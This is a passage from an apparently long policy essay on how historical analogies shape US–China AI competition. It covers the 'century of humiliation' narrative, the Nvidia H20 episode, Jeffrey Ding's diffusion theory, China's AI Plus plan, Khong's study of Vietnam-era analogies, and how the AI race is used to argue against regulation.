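People's Tribune (2013) is less kind to Kangxi, saying that he showed off his learning to his ministers but had no intention of changing what Chinese scholars studied. Li Bocong (2016), a philosopher of engineering, counts this exchange with Europe as the last of three chances that China missed. The first was Zheng He's fleets, which reached East Africa in the fifteenth century before the court stopped the voyages. The second was the private merchant fleets that later matched the Portuguese and Dutch until their own government helped to crush them.

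Huang draws nearly the opposite policy from the question. He agrees with Wu Guosheng, a historian of science, that Chinese culture values useful learning and has little tradition of pursuing knowledge for its own sake. He concludes that China is weak at going "from 0 to 1" (making original breakthroughs) and strong at going "from 1 to 10" (improving and selling what exists), and he would accept this and build on the strength. He thinks heavy state spending on basic research is a poor use of money, and would have government bodies and state companies create demand for AI products instead. Xi, by contrast, has repeatedly asked for original breakthroughs.

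The economist Justin Yifu Lin offers a third answer, that the imperial examinations drew talented people into memorising the classics. If Lin is right, the remedy is to change schools and careers, and Chinese culture is no obstacle.

The question is a poor basis for choosing among these policies. The historian Nathan Sivin compared it to asking why your name did not appear on page three of today's newspaper. Things that fail to happen do not usually have a single cause, and scholars can propose almost any difference between China and Europe as the cause with little risk of being refuted. Huang's team interviewed Chinese laboratories and companies, which rated their own technology much lower than the public does. Those interviews support his advice better than anything about the Ming dynasty does.

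### "Addicted" to American chips

The H20 is a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export controls. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. The next day, 15 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips, and the idea was to sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*.

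American technology executives often talk about "addictive" products. In China the word recalls Britain, which sold opium there for profit and went to war when the government tried to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* noted the word's "cultural undertones". That August, the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks "insulting". In the press accounts, the connection with opium came from journalists, and the officials may have objected just as much to the phrase "fourth best".

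The comparison pairs American chip companies with British merchants and Chinese regulators with Lin Zexu. In both cases a foreign seller benefits from the buyer's dependence, and Lutnick had just said that dependence was the aim of the chip sales. But Britain fought to sell China more opium than the Chinese government wanted, whereas the United States has spent years restricting the sale of chips that Chinese companies want to buy. Chips, unlike opium, also make their users more productive.

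The internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry then stepped up their efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The pressure was informal. On 31 July the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door" through which outsiders could track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. In August the company told suppliers to pause work on the chip.

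Self-reliance policy explains most of this without reference to the Opium Wars. Officials had reportedly been discouraging purchases of the H20 since at least September 2024, ten months before the remark. In September 2025 the internet regulator told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, although nobody had made an insulting remark about that chip. Huawei's chips were also improving, making it easier to do without Nvidia, though TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected* found Chinese companies reluctant to switch to weaker hardware.

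The evidence that Lutnick's insult led China to discourage H20 purchases is the timing and what unnamed officials told the Financial Times. The timing is weak evidence because there were hardly any H20 sales to discourage between April and mid-July, so a government that disliked the chip would have acted soon after 14 July whatever Lutnick said on the 15th. Officials who want to block a purchase for industrial reasons may also find it convenient to let foreigners blame an offensive remark.

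Beijing had not been uniformly hostile beforehand, however. That spring Vice-Premier He Lifeng told Nvidia's chief executive that China welcomed a deeper Nvidia presence, according to Fortune. Lutnick's words could have strengthened the hand of officials who disagreed, even without the association with opium, because he had told them the purpose of the sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the same reasoning in drier terms. It says the administration approved the H20 to keep Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself, which would have given a Chinese planner as good a reason to resist.

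The remark probably sped up or strengthened a decision that Beijing was going to make anyway. In public, officials complained about security. If humiliation had been their main motive, they would probably have said so, since the public would have sympathised.

### What experiments have found

Several researchers have tested whether reminders of humiliation change what Chinese people think. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two national survey experiments on Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016, when China was in dispute with its neighbours and the United States over the South China Sea. One presented a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded randomly chosen respondents of specific recent events. Both then asked people how well the government was handling such disputes.

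Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, report that respondents approved more of the government's performance after reading about a shared history of injustice at foreign hands. They also approved when the government made vague threats it did not carry out, but disapproved when it explicitly threatened to use force and then did nothing. A government can therefore gain support by talking about humiliation without having to act on it.

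It also takes a risk, because people who have learned to resent foreign bullying may blame their own government for putting up with it. In a parallel study that Weiss (2016) describes in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, disapproval rose among people who had been reminded of American bombers flying through China's declared air zone. Approval also dipped after each of two American naval patrols during the survey. Masterson, in *How Emotional Contagion Could Lead to Conflict with China*, adds that such resentment spreads from citizen to citizen and that no government can fully control it.

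Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao (2023) ran an experiment closer to the dispute over technology. They randomly assigned 1,890 urban Chinese to four groups of 460 to 493 people. One group read school-textbook passages that present the Boxers, who attacked foreigners and Chinese Christians around 1900, as heroes. Another read a balanced account by Chinese historians that included the Boxers' violence. A third read about the Chinese women's volleyball team winning Olympic gold in 2016, and a control group read about interior design.

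The textbook passages raised "victim sentiment", a measure of national shame and suspicion of foreigners, by 0.13 standard deviations, about enough to move a person from the median to the 55th percentile. Jinwen Wu's replication of the study confirms this. The passages did not change how much readers loved their country, but they made readers more likely to see foreign actions as attempts to slow China's rise and more supportive of a hard line on the trade dispute and the American sanctions on Huawei. The balanced account had no significant effect on victim sentiment.

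Almost all of the effect came from people without a college degree, for whom it was 0.2 standard deviations. Xu and Zhao found no significant effect among graduates. The people who set AI policy and run AI companies are graduates, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a reminder of the Boxers would sway them.

A small effect from one short reading is also hard to interpret. SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity* points out that most respondents had heard the story all their lives, so one more telling may show only a fraction of its influence. The effect may equally have worn off by the evening. Educated Chinese are also relatively hawkish. In five surveys that Weiss analysed, internet users and elites were more inclined than the general public to favour military strength, and a reminder of 1900 is unlikely to add much to that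 inclination, whatever its cause.

### How much the story explains

Many scholars see the humiliation story mainly as a tool for keeping the Party in power. *Education About Asia* describes how the Party uses it to justify its rule and its severe responses to foreign slights. Stevens (2025), in *Gripped by Fear*, calls the result "emotional nationalism" and argues that it directs discontent with daily life towards foreign enemies. The timing of the 1990s campaign is evidence for this view, and so are the experiments, in which the story raised support for the government and the political system.

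This explains why the Party tells the story so often, but the Party did not invent it. According to The Ideas Letter, the reformer Kang Youwei was arguing before the dynasty fell in 1912 that Europe was strong because of its machines and navies, not philosophy. In the 1920s and 1930s the Party's Nationalist rivals observed an annual National Humiliation Day. Xi grew up with the story and may believe it even as he exploits it.

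Another objection is that Western writers are too quick to explain China's actions by the Opium Wars. Much of what Chinese officials say about AI has little to do with those wars. When the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured China's legislature on AI in 2018, he drew his six historical lessons from the history of AI research, including that governments should fund basic science and tolerate failure. He did call AI a new "high ground" in strategic competition, but officials in countries that have not been invaded for centuries also describe it that way. The lecture appears in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

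Public enthusiasm for AI may also have more recent causes. In one survey, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 percent of Americans. Asterisk attributes this partly to national history but more to the 1990s, when over 24 million people lost jobs in state industry and the survivors learned to treat every new trend as the "last bus". In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, many of them afraid of falling behind their neighbours and worried about their own jobs rather than the country.

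Writers also disagree about how ambitious the story implies China should be. Read literally, the saying implies only that China must be too strong to beat. Huang says that China should aim for rough parity with the United States and not try to "crush" its opponent, and he warns against "technological nationalism" because Chinese companies need open markets. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) also argues that China's AI drive comes less from a wish for global dominance than from an inward-looking ideal of what the country should become.

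Other Chinese statements go beyond the fear of falling behind. In 2014, Xi told the academicians to catch up and then strive to overtake, and to help write the rules of new fields early. Li Donghong of Tsinghua University, quoted by Chinascope, sees technological revolutions as opportunities for latecomers because they can make the leaders' accumulated advantages less useful. Stevens thinks the story is about regaining what foreigners took, including China's former top rank.

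A country that wants only to avoid falling behind can still end up racing, because its position depends on how fast its rivals move. Xi compared technological competition to short-track speed skating, in which China accelerates and so does everyone else. If China wanted only parity, it would have to speed up whenever the United States did, and American officials who want as large a lead as possible would take this as proof that China wanted to win.

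## Industrial revolutions and the case for wide adoption

Chinese leaders remember the industrial revolutions as something their country missed. Others ask which countries gained most from them, and conclude that steam and electricity made a country powerful when thousands of factories, railways and offices used them, and that the inventor's nationality mattered much less. They expect the same of AI. If they are right, a country could build the best model and still lose ground to one whose hospitals, mines and small firms make better use of the second-best model.

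### Two accounts of how countries rise

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied exchanges of nuclear safety technology, makes the fullest case for wide adoption in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues against the "leading sector" account, which holds that a few new, fast-growing industries decide which country becomes most powerful. In this account, the country that innovates first in those industries earns something like monopoly profits and uses them to overtake its rivals. A government that believes this will fund cutting-edge research and try to stop the results from leaking abroad.

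Ding's own central claim, as Wellisz (2024) summarizes it in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, is that adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations rise. Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Doubling productivity in an industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy raises national output by about 2 percent, while a technology that makes half the economy 10 percent more productive raises it by 5 percent.

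Ding thinks the main obstacle to wide adoption is a shortage of people who can apply the technology, so he looks at "skill infrastructure", meaning the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

| Country | Leading-sector prediction | Diffusion prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, from the 1780s** | Leads through cotton and steam engines | Leads because many trades mechanise | Led |
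| **Germany, 1870–1914** | Takes the lead through chemicals | Falls short of the lead | Grew fast but did not lead in productivity |
| **United States, 1870–1914** | Trails Germany in the new sciences | Takes the lead because machine tools spread widely | Overtook Britain |
| **Japan, 1980s and 1990s** | Overtakes the United States through electronics | Falls short because computers spread too slowly | Did not overtake |

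Both accounts predict Britain's rise, so it can't help decide between them. The evidence comes mostly from only two cases, Germany's failure to take the economic lead and later Japan's. Ding adds a statistical study of software skills and computer use in a larger group of countries.

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate Ding's theory with him. One of them, David Kang, argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and then failed to reform its own. China has four times the American population, so its economy could match America's with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person 85 percent, whereas China's economy is now about 65 percent of the size of America's. These figures show that Japan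 was a serious challenger, but not that slow computerisation stopped it, since Japan's property and stock markets also crashed in those years.

### How machine tools spread in the United States

By 1913 German companies made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities trained the chemists who worked for them. American science was weaker, yet American output per person passed Britain's around the turn of the century and stayed well above Germany's. Ding credits the "American system of manufactures", in which specialised machine tools cut metal parts so nearly identical that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit.

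The method began in government armouries, which wanted guns that soldiers could repair with spare parts. By the mid-1820s John Hall was making rifles with interchangeable parts at Harpers Ferry in Virginia. A machine that could shape gun parts could also shape parts for other products, and over the following decades mechanics used the technique to make sewing machines, typewriters, bicycles and finally cars. Progress was slow. Around 1880 Singer, the leading maker of sewing machines, still employed people to file parts by hand. Henry Ford introduced his moving assembly line in 1913, nearly ninety years after Hall's rifles.

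Companies needed people to design, run and mend the machines. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states federal land to pay for colleges that taught "agriculture and the mechanic arts", and the number of engineers graduating each year rose from about 100 in 1870 to more than 4,000 in 1914. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia toolmaker, proposed a standard screw thread, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another. The Navy and the railways later adopted it. Mechanical engineers founded a national society in 1880. Very little of this required original science. Mechanics' institutes in Britain had earlier trained workers through evening lectures, and in the computer age universities trained people through computer science degrees.

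Electricity is the more popular comparison for AI, and it also spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Factory electrification came too late to explain how the United States had passed Britain, so Ding's argument depends on machine tools.

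Daniel Drezner, a political scientist in the roundtable, objects that the theory is hard to use, because few politicians will plan for a change in the balance of power decades ahead and nobody can be sure in advance which technology will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make an informed guess. In China Leadership Monitor, he cites a study of job advertisements which found that machine learning was more likely to be a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

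The theory also assumes that latecomers can obtain the technology. American factories did well without leading in chemistry partly because they could buy German dyes. When the British blockade cut off the supply during the First World War, American textile mills ran short. Chinese officials who worry about foreign chokepoints fear this kind of dependence. If the United States can keep the best chips and models from China, it will matter a good deal who makes them.

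Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt AI widely, because it has more software engineers across its economy and its companies adopted earlier digital technology faster. He also thinks US officials worry too much about innovations leaking to China, and warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's supply of AI engineers. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025), he still argued that implementation matters more than innovation.

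### AI Plus

China made wide use of AI a national target in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as "AI Plus", covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The government wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants AI taught at every level of education, more tolerance for failed trials, and course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects.

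Most of this is close to what Ding's theory would recommend. But the State Council also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, so China is still pursuing frontier AI alongside adoption.

The targets may be easier to meet than they sound. The government's list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, so people could help meet the target just by replacing an old phone. Figures for industry are also unclear. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) gave the planning agency's estimate that AI's penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 percent. Two days later, Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) quoted an industry ministry official who put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent. The two agencies are probably measuring different things, and neither figure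 shows how much work AI does in a company that has "adopted" it. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable on Ding's book, warns that technical systems that look coherent from afar are often uneven and "prone to overstatement".

Some newer plans are more specific. In October 2026 the industry ministry set a goal of putting AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). China has also set up more than 30 national bases where companies can test AI applications, which makes them cheaper to adopt.

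### Encircling the cities

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials, wants China to spread its AI across the world. In *China's AI Strategy*, published in September 2025, he likens American companies to Daoists seeking immortality, because they hope for a sudden breakthrough to a godlike machine. He sees Chinese AI as more like a skilled craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. He compares China's habit of releasing open models to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power.

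In Di's version, the countryside is the world outside China and the United States. More than six billion people live there, and he thinks whoever gets their data and money will improve fastest. He therefore wants China to adopt a "land-grabbing" mentality and use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He expects a "price revolution" in AI like the one Chinese factories caused in manufactured goods.

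But a company in Brazil can download an open Chinese model and run it on its own computers without sending China any data or money. Di's strategy therefore works better for products that stay connected to their maker, such as the driverless cars and surgical systems on his list.

Ding's theory explains how a country becomes more productive by using a technology at home. Foreign users don't directly contribute to that, so Di's argument needs a different theory. He is betting that a large market abroad will bring data, income and influence. He also rejects part of the industrial comparison, saying that cars put coachmen out of work but created many more jobs for drivers, whereas AI will destroy jobs and create few new ones.

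### The American version

*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (Just Security, 2025), an essay that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, promoted in July 2025, rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project, an arms race or a moonshot. All three suggest a project with an end point, whereas the essay describes AI as a long effort to get useful tools into classrooms, factories and the armed forces. Americans remember Alexander Graham Bell, who invented the telephone, but not Theodore Vail, who built the national network. The essay's model is the Rural Electrification Administration, which in the 1930s held events to show country people that electricity was safe and what a refrigerator could do. Libraries could hold similar events to introduce people to AI.

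RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" for similar reasons, and a Lawfare article argues that even AGI would be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon". Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, considers "marathoners" the largest camp among experts in both countries. The "sprinters", who expect the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage, include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Sprinters want enormous data centres for training models, while marathoners want smaller ones near users.

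The Trump administration describes AI competition as a sprint, but it often argues for wide adoption. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" that America must win as it won the space race. But the plan says the prize will go to whoever has the largest "ecosystem", which depends on how many people use it, whereas the number of users did not decide the space race.

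Much of the plan follows from that claim. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived by AGORA, identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck. It calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry, more training in AI skills and places where companies can test new tools. On the day the administration released the plan, Trump also signed an order to promote exports of American AI, a policy similar to what Di wants for China. But the White House also insists that America must have the most powerful systems.

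### The six tasks

The industrial comparison leads to much calmer answers to Khong's six tasks than the other analogies do. Its supporters define the situation as the gradual spread of a useful technology, and the stake as long-run economic strength. They propose training people and helping organisations change how they work, and they expect this to succeed because the countries that used earlier technologies most widely came out ahead. They think it right that the whole population should share in the benefits, and the CNAS essay adds that a democracy needs the public's consent. They warn that a country could win on benchmarks and then repeat Germany's or Japan's experience.

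The prediction of success needs the most caution, because neither Britain nor the United States became the leading economy by carrying out a national plan for adoption. The armouries wanted guns that were easy to repair, and Congress funded the colleges for farmers as well as mechanics. History suggests that wide adoption makes a country stronger, but gives much less reason to think that a government can achieve it by a target date. Ding raises the possibility that decentralised systems are better at producing the right skills, which would be a problem for Beijing.

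### What the comparison hides

Productivity is a poor guide to military strength in the short run. Britain needed only a few steamships like the *Nemesis* to defeat China's river defences. Germany's chemical industry supplied the nitrates for explosives after the British navy cut off imports from Chile, and the chlorine for the gas attack at Ypres in 1915, though it did not make Germany the world's leading economy. An AI system that could break into a rival's military networks would likewise be dangerous even if few of its owner's factories used AI. Di mentions military systems only at the end of a list of exports that begins with driverless cars and household robots.

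The comparison also makes it easy to forget that steam power caused many accidents. In April 1865 boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, and more than 1,100 people died. American mechanical engineers did not publish a national boiler code until 1915, more than a century after the first steamboat on that river. A flaw in an AI model could harm more people than a faulty boiler, which endangered only those nearby, because every copy of the model has the same flaw. The White House admits in its plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which is hard to reconcile with a "try-first" culture.

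Finally, AI may not improve at the steady pace people expect when they compare it to electricity. AI already does some of the research that improves AI, whereas generators never designed better generators. AI could also remove the obstacle at the centre of Ding's theory. Earlier technologies took decades to spread largely because people had to learn to use them and reorganise their work. AI that could do an engineer's job might do much of that adapting itself, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the roundtable whether this makes AI unlike anything before it.

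Given this uncertainty, Webster recommends planning for a marathon but being ready to sprint. In August 2025 he thought AGI unlikely in the near term, and he argued that policies for adoption would be easy to scale up if he was wrong. This plan depends on officials noticing a jump in capability soon enough to respond, and Webster concedes that advances in AI can be slow to recognise. A government relying on productivity figures would not have seen that electricity mattered until the 1920s.

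## Do analogies shape decisions or only justify them?

Most of the comparisons described so far come from speeches, reports and essays meant to persuade. A senator who calls for a new Manhattan Project may have reached that view by studying the original, or may have already wanted the money and looked for a respectable precedent. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve policy by correcting the history. An official who favours a crash programme because of what the Manhattan Project achieved might reconsider on learning how little it resembles the AI industry, but one who only needed a slogan would switch to another analogy, such as the Apollo programme.

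If analogies shape decisions, officials should use them among themselves before they choose, and the analogy should explain why they preferred one option to close alternatives. If leaders use analogies only to justify decisions, the analogies should appear mainly in public, after the choice, and should suit whatever the leader wanted to do. Explaining the choice between close alternatives is the hardest test, because almost any analogy can explain why a government acted at all, but few can explain why it sent 50,000 more troops instead of mobilising the whole country.

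### Vietnam in 1965

Khong applied these tests to Lyndon Johnson's decisions to fight in Vietnam. He interviewed senior officials and read recently declassified documents, so he could compare what they told the public with what they told one another. He concluded that the three most important analogies were Munich, the Korean War and Dien Bien Phu. In the Korean War, American troops saved South Korea from a communist invasion. Dien Bien Phu was the fortress where Vietnamese communists defeated a French army in 1954.

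By July 1965 South Vietnam, an American ally, was losing to communist insurgents backed by the North. On 27 July President Johnson described five options for the war to the National Security Council. Officials had drawn two lessons from the Korean War that were relevant to these options. Fighting had saved South Korea, but when American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, China entered the war and drove them back.

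| Option | What the Korean War suggested |
|---|---|
| Bomb the North with the full strength of Strategic Air Command | Too likely to bring China in |
| Withdraw | Wrong, because fighting had saved South Korea |
| Stay at the existing troop level | Not enough to stop the North |
| Call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing | Too likely to bring China in |
| Give commanders the troops they asked for, without a national mobilisation | Strong enough to work and restrained enough to keep China out |

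Johnson chose the last option. He told the Council that if the United States went on a war footing, North Vietnam would ask China and the Soviet Union for more help. The next day he announced that American forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000.

The Munich analogy explains much less than the Korean one. Johnson cited Munich in public when he announced the troop deployment, and it was a reason not to withdraw, but nobody could have used it to choose among all-out bombing, mobilisation and a limited build-up. Khong argues that the Korean analogy also explains why Johnson increased the bombing of North Vietnam gradually that spring.

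George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against sending troops to Vietnam by pointing out that France had lost there with 250,000 experienced soldiers. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in a memo of 30 June that France had been fighting a colonial war with a divided public, whereas South Vietnam had asked the United States for help. Most of Johnson's advisers agreed with Bundy.

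Ball had also attacked the Korean analogy, in a memo of October 1964. In Korea, the United States had a UN mandate and an ally with a stable government, and the enemy had crossed the border in a massed invasion. None of this was true of Vietnam, but his colleagues kept using the comparison. They found differences more readily in the analogy whose conclusion they disliked than in the Korean one, as one would expect of people who had already made up their minds. Khong attributes the mistake to ordinary psychology rather than bad faith.

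Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had worked for President Kennedy, wrote in 1966 that even the statesman cannot be sure whether an analogy led to a decision or merely justified one already made. The political scientist Larry Berman argued in 1982 that Johnson refused to mobilise because a fight in Congress over reserves and money would have endangered his Great Society social programmes. This rival explanation predicts the same choice in July as the Korean analogy does, but it explains the gradual bombing less well, since Johnson needed no new vote in Congress to bomb harder.

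Officials could also have feared Chinese intervention without thinking of Korea, because China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first atomic bomb the previous October. The interviews took place about two decades after the events, when officials might have preferred to remember learning from history. Khong does show that officials used the Korean analogy in private before they decided, and that it fits the details of their decision. He cannot show that Johnson would have chosen differently without it, but he still shows far more than anyone has shown about the role of analogies in AI decisions.

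### Counting the race in print

The closest thing to a count for AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019, looking for descriptions of AI development as a contest. The search covered military contests ("arms race"), historical ones ("Cold War" or "Sputnik moment"), contests for territory or for resources such as talent, and any other rivalry between governments or companies.

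The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 and then fell as coverage became more varied. The peak came two years before China published its plan for AI leadership, so the plan cannot have started the habit of writing about AI as a contest. Some of those early articles may have been about companies, which the count also covers.

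CSET also classified each writer's or speaker's reason for using competitive language. Most were explaining the state of the world, though a growing share wanted to change policy or criticise the idea of a contest. In the United States, people from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used it to urge change. All three had budgets or policies to argue for, which fits the sceptics' view. But a count of published words does not measure what these people thought in private. CSET also did not report how much of this language referred to history, so its figures are a better guide to the use of the race metaphor than to the use of Sputnik or Cold War analogies.

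In "AI is Discursive, AI is Material", Liu and Widder compared official American and Chinese statements about DeepSeek's R1 with posts on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The two governments drew opposite conclusions from the Nvidia H800, the reduced-specification chip DeepSeek had used to train the model. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing around the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua argued on its website that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold Chinese AI back, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate.

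Each government thus found support in R1 for a policy it already had. Online discussions fit this pattern less neatly. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price, while engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek also pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build enormous data centres, although R1 might have weakened the case for them, since DeepSeek had needed much less computing power than people expected.

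Liu and Widder describe a loop in which talk of a race helps governments justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, US export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip. A Chinese company did well with it, and American politicians treated the company's success as a reason for more controls. If they are right about this loop, a comparison can affect policy even when the first people to use it did not believe it, because rivals respond to the policy in ways that make the comparison more accurate.

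### The race as an argument against regulation

American technology companies were warning about China well before the current AI boom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has compiled a timeline of these warnings, which it says grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that consent rules for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included a reply to any proposal to split up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Two years earlier Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government and went jogging around Tiananmen Square.

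In September 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar case in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. A year later an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce used the AI race to argue against a federal privacy bill. The antitrust and privacy bills had little in common except that the companies disliked them, yet the arguments against them were much the same. This suggests that the companies did not arrive at their positions by reasoning from the rivalry with China.

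A historical analogy also helped shape a new institution. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, closed in October 2021. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, and its director, Ylli Bajraktari, then founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. They modelled it on a 1956 Rockefeller project that had studied American Cold War strategy.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* takes the story up to May 2026. It is a well-sourced account by critics of the race, published by an outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research groups that influenced Biden's China policy. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Similar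 statements followed from the government and the industry:

- David Sacks, January 2025: DeepSeek's success showed that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.
- JD Vance, the vice-president, February 2025: too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces.
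- OpenAI, March 2025: the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In its advice on the administration's AI plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
- Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, spring 2026: the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, had just appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules.
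- Doug Kelly, who runs a lobbying group funded by Meta, spring 2026: politicians such as Sanders who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign against American data centres.

The race with China can be a useful argument for people who want to avoid regulation, but it is not always decisive. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. However, President Biden rejected the antitrust argument in July 2021, in an executive order that called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, said America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99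 votes to 1.

An analogy used in private may still be meant to persuade. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. An official quoted in a New Yorker report, which Transformer cites, concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman made the comparison in private and before any decision, as someone reasoning from it would, but he was asking for money. Private statements are good evidence of what people think only if they were not trying to win over their audience. The memos to Johnson about Vietnam have the same weakness, because their writers also wanted to persuade him.

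### One race, opposite policies

The race metaphor does not help people choose between competing chip export policies, and knowing that someone wants to win does not predict which policy they favour. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China so that the United States will win. Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need to win the AI race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

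People's ideas of what AI resembles predict their policies better. Several of Biden's officials thought AGI might come soon and suddenly, and the country that built it first would keep a lasting advantage. If so, AI is rather like the atomic bomb in 1945, and it makes sense to deny China the means to build it. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In June 2025, Sacks defined winning as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). That definition is closer to the industrial comparison, and it favours exports.

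Policy therefore changed along with beliefs, as we would expect if comparisons shape decisions. But the officials' backgrounds changed too. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Companies' positions also match their interests, since Nvidia earns money from exports and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips. People whose comparison conflicts with their commercial interest would be the most informative, but they are hard to find. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others accept his comparison with the Manhattan Project, but he has also bet on it, which he would have less reason to do if he didn't believe it.

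### How well analogies persuade the public

Sceptics assume that analogies help leaders to sell policies. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (Blair and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that tested this with 4,444 Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, sex, race and region. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 and a fictional president's response. Some, picked at random, also read a historical comparison that the president gave as his reason.

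| Date | Participants | Crisis and response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1,166 | China threatens Taiwan, and the president sends troops | Munich |
| | | China builds a base in Panama, and he orders a blockade | Cuban missile crisis |
| May 2024 | 1,809 | Myanmar massacres the Rohingya, a minority, and he orders airstrikes | Bosnian War |
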